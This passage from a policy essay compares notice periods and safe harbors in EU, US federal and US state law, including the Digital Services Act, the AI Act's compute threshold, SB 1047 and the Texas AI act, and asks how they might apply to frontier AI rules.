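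ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to go through this process. The law counts users of ChatGPT's search feature, and OpenAI has had to publish the figure. The first two counts below come from Search Engine Land, the third from Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), the fourth from PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

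| Six-month count | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million |
| To March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| To September 2025 | about 120 million |
| To March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| To September 2026 | 185.6 million |

If growth was steady between the second and third counts, the average passed the 45 million threshold around mid-April 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI published a figure above the threshold. In February 2026 the Commission said it aimed to finish its review by the end of March, but it did not designate ChatGPT until 31 August. The duties therefore begin at the end of December 2026, about 20 months after the average passed the threshold.

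OpenAI had much more warning than the four guaranteed months, because it could watch its own user numbers. But it could not know whether the Commission would treat a chatbot that also searches the web as a search engine. Waiting for the official decision added uncertainty for the company and left the public without the stricter safeguards for well over a year.

The process can also move fast. Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping site, opened its EU marketplace in April 2023, and the Commission designated it on 31 May 2024. According to PPC Land's timeline, the Commission opened proceedings on 31 October 2024, about a month after Temu's duties began. In May 2026 it fined the company €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. Four months' notice may be short for a company that has never done such an assessment.

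### Ten months for gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes both financial and user thresholds. The company must have had yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a service that had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

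Under the Digital Markets Act, a company has two months to notify the Commission once it meets the thresholds, the Commission has 45 working days to designate it, and the company then has six months to comply, which is about ten months in total. The three-year test gives much more warning, because a company that passes the user thresholds for the first time knows that the presumption is at least two more years away. In the first round, companies had until 3 July 2023 to notify and until 6 March 2024 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Markets Act* (2023).

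The European Commission explained that gatekeepers must set up a compliance department and report planned mergers from the day of designation. A company can do both quickly, and both help the regulator during the six months before the other duties apply.

A gatekeeper candidate can also argue that it should not be designated despite its size. If its arguments are strong enough, the Commission may investigate before deciding, and the duties do not start until the Commission designates the company. Under the AI Act, a developer must comply even while it contests its classification.

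### A company's size on one day in June

American securities law gives companies notice by measuring their size months before their reporting deadlines change. A company with publicly traded shares becomes a "large accelerated filer", with a shorter deadline for its annual report, if outside investors hold shares worth at least $700 million on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter and it has filed public reports for at least 12 months. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* describes this test. For a company whose financial year ends in December, the measurement falls at the end of June. The new status begins at the end of the year, and the first annual report under the shorter deadline is due around the start of March, about eight months after the measurement.

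The rules also phase in the heavier duties. A company in a middle category may need an outside auditor to vouch for its financial controls before it faces the earliest filing deadlines. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, have eased one of the steps. According to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Publishes CD&I On Filer Status Determination*, a company that finds in mid-2025 that it has outgrown the category for smaller companies does not become an accelerated filer at the end of that year and has at least another year.

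A share price on a single day is a noisy measurement, like a single run of an AI test. Reed Smith's *SEC proposes major reforms to shelf registration eligibility* reports that in May 2026 the SEC proposed averaging the price over the last ten trading days of the quarter. The proposal would also raise the threshold to $2 billion and require a company to meet it two years in a row, after at least five years of public reporting. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* describes the five-year wait as time for newer companies to build up their staff and systems. Averaging and repeated measurement would also help with noisy AI test scores, but waiting a second year would be too slow for a model that is already dangerous.

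### Two triggers that went wrong

A 1984 American car safety rule had a trigger that could cancel duties instead of starting them. The Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install passive restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. They had to equip 10% of new cars from September 1986, 25% from September 1987, 40% from September 1988, and all new cars from September 1989. The department would drop the final requirement if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the country's population had passed seat-belt laws that met federal criteria.

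Carmakers prepared for the automatic-restraint requirement while trying to get it cancelled. They met the yearly quotas mostly with automatic belts, which cost less than airbags. The big American carmakers also paid for a campaign to persuade state legislatures to pass seat-belt laws, because the requirement would lapse if qualifying laws covered two-thirds of the population. Many states passed seat-belt laws, but some did not meet the federal criteria. Coverage never reached two-thirds, and the full requirement took effect on schedule.

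The quotas made the uncertainty manageable, because no carmaker could just wait for 1989. The cancellation clause gave the industry a reason to spend money to influence the trigger. That lobbying probably saved lives, since more people wore seat belts. A developer that avoids a duty by scoring lower on a capability test produces no such benefit.

The American export controls on supercomputers failed because the speed figure that defined them kept going out of date. The rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 the limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 2,000 MTOPS. By 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000. Buyers could also link many ordinary machines together, which the measure handled badly, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier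 Model”*.

Congress had slowed updates to the threshold. From 1997, an increase could take effect only 180 days after the president reported it to Congress, a wait that legislators later cut to 60 days. If the threshold is too low, this notice protects nobody, because companies still need licenses for ordinary products during the wait. The 180-day wait in the FRONTIER Act's July text would likewise mainly hurt the companies that a higher threshold would exempt.

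### What two weeks means in the AI Act

Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the company gives notice to the regulator, rather than the reverse. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The developer gets no time to prepare after the model passes that threshold.

| Law | Measure | Time from official decision or crossing to duties |
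|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | 4 months after notification |
| Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, and users | 6 months after designation, with two duties at once |
| US securities law | $700 million of publicly held shares | About 6 months from measurement to new status |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^25 training operations | None |

A developer's warning therefore has to come from its own plans. Suppose a company trains a model with 4.6 × 10^26 operations, the size of Grok-3, at a steady rate over 100 days. It passes the 10^25 threshold on the third day. A smaller run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations over the same period passes it on day 84. If the company decides the size of a run six months before starting it, it has about six months' warning for the larger run and almost nine for the smaller one. Neither is enough for a 12-month compliance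 program, so a newcomer would have to start preparing before it had decided on the run. The leading developers crossed the threshold long ago and can reuse their existing programs.

Companies that do not plan to cross the threshold get the least warning. The Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations crosses the threshold if further training adds more than a quarter of that amount. A company might decide on the extra training only weeks before it crosses.

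Companies that modify someone else's model can also fall under the rules. The Commission regards a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, and the original is already under the stricter rules, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. That much compute would cost about $2.3 million at the 2024 chip prices that Heim and Koessler used.

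The Commission has been more lenient than the law's text. It said it would treat a company as acting in good faith if the company had signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice but could not follow all of it at once, particularly in the first year after August 2025. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025. Later versions count as the same model, so a version released today can have that deadline too. These arrangements helped existing developers, but they do not help a company that trains its first very large model now.

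### Whether the comparison holds

Supporters of notice periods for AI can point to these laws. Opponents can answer that users and revenue change slowly and that auditors check them, which is true of revenue but only partly true of users. ChatGPT's user count nearly quadrupled in six months and then almost tripled in the next six. According to the European Commission's list of designated services, the companies report the user counts themselves. Disputes over how to count are not unique to AI. LinkedIn has 45.2 million logged-in users, barely over the threshold, but 132.5 million visits from people who are not logged in. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, challenged its designation in court and lost in September 2025.

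The more important difference is that waiting carries more risk with AI models than with platforms. A platform with 46 million users is about as risky as one with 44 million, so four more months at that size changes little. But a single release can turn a model that couldn't help with an attack into one that can, and every user gets that ability on the first day. Leading models also improve during the notice period. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task they can complete roughly doubles in four months, triples in six and grows tenfold in a year. By the end of a year's notice, the model that triggered the duties would probably have several stronger successors.

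The worse the possible harm, the shorter the notice should be. In the earlier worked example, a month of notice saves an unprepared company up to $10 million. If the feared harm is a $1 billion cyberattack, an extra month is worth it only if the model has less than a 1% chance of causing one in that month. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the chance must be below 0.01%. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, which is also a reason to keep notice short for the gravest dangers and allow more for paperwork requirements.

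Governments already make exceptions to notice periods. American agencies normally have to leave at least 30 to 60 days between publishing a final rule and enforcing it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule banning sales of certain advanced AI chips to China. An AI law could similarly require a developer to report crossing the capability threshold to the regulator and restrict access to the model within days, but allow several months to arrange a full outside audit.

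Short notice does not work for protection against theft, which is one of the most urgent duties and one of the slowest to meet. Holding back the release doesn't solve the problem, because a thief can steal an unreleased model. The developer needs security in place before it trains the model.

### Preparing before the crossing

When a duty takes a long time to meet, lawmakers can set a lower threshold at which a company must start to prepare. The Digital Services Act does this in a modest way, since platforms have to count their users and publish the number long before they reach 45 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission generally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose, and its developer has to keep technical documentation. But that duty does little to prepare a company for the safety work that becomes compulsory at 10^25 operations.

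A preparation line at 10^24 operations would give about 18 months' warning to a developer whose training runs grow at the rate Epoch AI forecasts for the largest ones. If the lines were based on METR's time horizon instead, lawmakers would have to set the lower one at about a tenth of the upper one to give 12 months' warning. They would have to set it lower still to allow for models that arrive ahead of the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

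The further down the lower line is set, the more it covers developers that will never build a dangerous model, and they object to it for the same reason they object to a fixed date. Their cost depends on what the lower line requires. Writing a security plan, naming the people responsible and finding an outside tester are much cheaper than carrying out the whole program, and they also take a newcomer longest to arrange in a hurry.

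## Which safe harbors make duties more predictable?

Even with a long notice period, a company may not know whether the rules cover its model, how much work will satisfy the regulator, or what a mistake will cost. Lawmakers try to settle these questions with safe harbors, provisions that protect a company from liability, or presume that it complies, if it takes specified steps. A safe harbor makes planning easier only if the company can tell whether it has taken those steps.

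### Whether the rules cover a model

A company can use proof to overturn the AI Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Article 52* has the current procedure.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains how it handles a company's arguments. The company describes what its model can do, using test results or, if training has not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission then considers how the model compares with the most advanced models at the time and how far its compute exceeds the threshold. If the Commission plans to refuse, it sends the company a draft decision to respond to. A company that succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

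Smaller developers should find this safe harbor easier to use each year, as models just above the threshold fall further behind the leading models. The moving standard that makes a relative trigger hard to plan for helps them here.

Timing is the main problem, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and the stricter duties apply in the meantime. In the earlier example, a company that decided on a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations six months before starting it had almost nine months before crossing the threshold. If it notifies the Commission at once and gets a favorable answer within that time, it never has to comply with those duties, but at that stage it can offer only forecasts. If the answer comes after the crossing, a company without a compliance program loses $10 million for each month it holds the model back, using the worked example's figures. A deadline like the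 45 working days for designating gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act would remove much of this uncertainty.

The law firm DLA Piper notes that the criteria are qualitative and leave the Commission wide discretion. A company may also struggle to show that unexpected abilities have not emerged in its model and will not emerge later. Good safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission regards a model with safeguards as one that still poses systemic risk, which the company has to keep managing.

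Companies get firmer protection when they measure compute. The Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the company's best judgment, is accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. It would still have to notify the Commission once it knew. The Commission also lists work that companies need not count, such as safety testing and failed experiments whose results they discard. American state laws leave some of these questions open.

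### The exemption California dropped

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early draft of the bill that let developers make their own "positive safety determination" if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that their model had a hazardous capability. Such a capability was one that could help cause the mass casualties or large-scale damage that the bill aimed to prevent.

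By June 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) called this a limited duty exemption. Before training, a developer could determine that its model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. It could reach that conclusion if the new model would be no more capable in general than another exempt model, or than a model outside the bill that clearly had no hazardous capability. The developer then had to certify the basis for its decision to a new state office, under penalty of perjury. Exempt models were not subject to the bill's other main duties.

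The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer had to train a model to determine what it could do, but could not train it until it had made that determination. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, quotes this objection and also describes the timing as confusing.

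The Chamber overstated its case, because a developer without an exemption could still train its model if it first met the bill's other requirements, such as protection against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. But the exemption was close to useless for the leading developers, because nobody can honestly certify the limits of a model more capable than any before it. A developer a year behind the leaders could have qualified easily by comparing its model to an exempt one. Like the bill's performance clause, that comparison could miss a specialized biology model.

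Critics also objected to the perjury clause. Chris Lengerich warned that a developer that got its prediction wrong might go to jail. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* disputes such claims. Perjury normally requires a deliberate falsehood, and the June text protected honest mistakes. A developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith was safe if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. This safe harbor removed the fear of punishment but not the larger cost of delay. In the worked example, an unprepared company would have had to keep its model idle for the 12 months its program takes, at a cost of $120 million.

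The Assembly committee removed the exemption later that month. According to its analysis, the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The July version, as the law firm Foley describes it, required every covered developer to have a written safety protocol before training and a risk assessment before commercial or public use. The change raised compliance costs for developers behind the leaders.

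In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in American accident law. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan and whether the developer had followed it. A good plan would have helped the developer's defense but not guaranteed immunity. Brookings concluded that the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied the standard for hundreds of years. The final bill also limited the fine for a first violation, excluding damages, to 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in compute to train.

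The governor vetoed the bill, so no court tested either version. Under the exemption, a developer could have known before training whether the duties applied, but only by making a prediction that was often impossible. Under reasonable care, a developer could have asked its lawyers for advice at any time, but would have learned for certain whether it had met that standard only after something went wrong.

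### What the Code of Practice gives its signatories

For companies that know they are covered, a harmonised standard is the strongest protection in EU law, but none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Commission's substitute is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mondaq reports that the Commission has confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

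The code gives less protection than a standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance. For companies that sign, the Commission promises to focus on whether they follow the code. It may also reduce a fine because of commitments a company has carried out, but it does not have to. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

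Most leading developers have signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI complained that the copyright rules went too far and signed only the safety and security chapter, so it gets no benefit from the code's transparency and copyright chapters. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that another code, on labeling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories.

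Meta refused to sign the AI Act's code of practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. But a company that dislikes the Act also has reasons to dislike a code that spells out its duties, so uncertainty may not have been Meta's main objection.

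Still, parts of the code are unclear. One measure requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to interpret that measure and two related ones. It applies the methods lawyers use to interpret statutes and ends with a detailed checklist. The checklist should help, but it came out 15 months after the code and nearly three months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

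Signatories and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also meet in a taskforce to discuss what the measures require. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained that a developer's risk assessment can include how people use a model after release. The AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, the day after its enforcement powers began.

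One objection to this arrangement is that it lets large firms write their own terms. Signatories hear the regulator's interpretation first and can argue with it, while a small developer that has not signed reads about it weeks later. The July meeting gives some evidence against this. Some developers want "marginal risk" clauses, which let them weigh only the danger their model adds to what other models already pose, but the AI Office said they could use these only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Regulators also need developers' help to write workable rules, since developers know most about how their models behave.

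### The code since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month it gained the power to impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one of which covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Most such developers have signed the code, so signing probably did not spare them from requests.

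The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Any of them could have avoided the request by doing either, whether or not it had signed the code. This suggests that the AI Office begins with companies it has not heard from.

The AI Office also has to choose its cases. Soares reports that in July it had 34 people on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told her that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If it does, signing will make the questions leading developers face more predictable but won't reduce their number.

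### American frameworks and certificates

American states have borrowed an existing framework, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It describes how an organization should govern, identify, measure and manage AI risks.

Under Colorado's 2024 law, a company accused of a violation had a defense if it had found and corrected the problem itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and was following the NIST framework, a similar international standard or another framework that the state accepted. The company had to prove both. Legislators replaced the law before its duties began, so no company ever used the defense.

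Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits building or using AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. A company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through testing or outside feedback. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review is also protected, but only if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognized framework.

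"Substantially complies" is hard to judge because NIST wrote its framework for organizations to adapt, says its recommended actions are not a checklist, and sets no threshold for compliance. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same company, and the company would learn who was right only in court. A safe harbor like this moves the uncertainty from the legal duty to the framework. It can still help, since a company can hire a consultant who knows the framework and a judge will probably respect serious, documented work, but a finance department cannot tell how much documentation is enough.

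Under California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to set safety requirements and certify developers that met them. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries its AI had caused. A developer would have known before releasing a product whether it had that protection. The 2025 version stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May.

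Private certifiers could update their requirements much faster than a legislature. However, developers would choose and pay them, so a strict certifier might lose clients. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The state could limit the damage by withdrawing approval from lax certifiers, but it would need enough expertise to recognize them. Private certifiers were meant to reduce its need for that expertise.

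Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act) in June 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers make mistakes while using AI for their clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behavior, and tell professionals about its known failures. The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant failure. Developers that acted recklessly would get no protection.

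The RISE Act's conditions are the easiest in this group to plan for, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document on time. They are also the least closely tied to safety, since a developer could publish an honest account of a model that makes frequent mistakes and still be protected, leaving the professional liable. Supporters can reply that a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses is well placed to catch its errors, and that openness has value of its own. That reply fails for harms such as cyberattacks, where the person using the model causes the harm. The bill does not cover those cases, and a similar immunity for frontier developers would be much harder to defend.

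### What happens after a mistake

A cure period gives a company time to correct a violation before the government may punish it. In Texas, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. To avoid a lawsuit, the company has to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies to prevent a repeat. The fine is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a company can cure but does not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it cannot cure.

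A cure period can work like a short notice period. Suppose the company in the worked example faces a trigger that binds at once, but may keep its model on sale for 60 days while it catches up. If its model crosses in month 6, it loses four months of sales instead of six, and its total cost in that case falls from $80 million to $60 million. This lowers the expected cost of starting the program now from $38 million to $32 million. For smaller failures, such as a late report, 60 days would usually be enough to avoid the cost.

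The drawback of a cure period is that a company may wait for the first notice of a violation before it complies. That delay matters little for paperwork, but a developer cannot undo the theft of its model or take back a model whose files it has published for anyone to download. Lawmakers could limit cure periods to duties whose breach does no lasting harm.

The EU has no fixed cure period for general-purpose models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission sends a company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and the company has at least 21 days to respond. The company can also see the documents the findings mention, except for confidential passages. The Commission can accept a company's commitments to fix a problem and make them binding, so companies can in effect negotiate a cure. In urgent cases, though, it can keep a model off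 the market for an apparent violation before opening formal proceedings, and companies can't plan for that as they can for the 21-day response period.

Protection for good-faith testing matters more for a capability trigger than for most rules because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned, a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one starts new duties. The Colorado and Texas defenses reduce that problem by rewarding companies that find their own violations. They could not eliminate it for a capability trigger, because a developer that found a dangerous ability would still have to comply with the new duties and would avoid only a penalty for not having known earlier.

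California's SB 53 protects honest mistakes more directly. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer can therefore report a test result as uncertain without fearing a penalty if later tests contradict it. The protection is weaker for a developer that never ran the test, since a confident statement without evidence may not count as reasonable.

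### Evidence from data security

Data-security law offers the closest precedent for protecting companies that follow a recognized framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a business a defense against lawsuits claiming that its inadequate security led to a data breach. To qualify, the business must have a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, including one from NIST. The requirements depend on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. Connecticut, Utah and other states later passed similar laws.

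Ohio's law deals well with the objection that fixed checklists become outdated. When the publisher of a framework revises it, businesses have one year to conform to the new version, and legislators don't have to vote on the change. An AI law could do the same, although a year is a long time when leading models' time horizons grow tenfold in that period. The Commission's code has no equally clear rule, so signatories cannot always tell when a new interpretation takes effect.

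There is little evidence on whether Ohio's law has improved security or made lawsuits more predictable. Companies usually settle breach cases, so courts have had few chances to decide what "reasonably conforms" means. A business can raise the defense only after it is sued, and it must prove its own compliance. The defense may have its largest effect in settlement talks, which researchers cannot easily observe.

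There is better evidence on an older kind of safe harbor. Many state laws require organizations that lose personal data to tell the people affected, but exempt data that was encrypted. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), by the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, found no fall in publicized data losses among American hospitals that used encryption software, and an increase in losses through internal fraud and missing equipment. Hospitals that felt protected may have become less careful about risks that encryption does not stop, such as a dishonest employee with a password. The hospitals that bought the software may also have differed from the others in ways the economists could not measure.

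If the result carries over to AI, a safe harbor that depends on a single measure, such as passing one test, is riskier than one that depends on a whole program. But a whole program is harder to define, so companies will be less sure they qualify. Lawmakers could reduce this tradeoff by using a checklist for duties that are easy to specify, such as what a report must contain and when it is due, and leaving the rest to a standard like reasonable care. They could also make the protection a rebuttable presumption instead of full immunity, so that a company that met the conditions but ignored an obvious danger could still lose in court.

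The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Uncertainty removed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal to the Commission (AI Act) | Whether a large but unexceptional model is covered | No deadline for an answer, and duties apply in the meantime |
| Self-certified exemption (early SB 1047) | Whether a model is covered, before training | Leading developers would have to predict what a new model can do |
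| Harmonised standard (AI Act) | What is enough | None exists yet for general-purpose models |
| Code of Practice (AI Act) | Which measures the regulator will check | No presumption of compliance, and some terms are unclear |
| Defense for following the NIST framework (Colorado 2024, Texas) | Whether a company is liable for a violation it found itself | The framework has no pass mark |
| Private certification (SB 813) | Whether a developer has protection in court, before release | Developers pay their own certifiers |
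| Conditional immunity (RISE Act) | Liability for professionals' mistakes | Honest publication is enough, however unreliable the model |
| Cure period (Texas) | The cost of a first mistake | No use against harm that nobody can undo |
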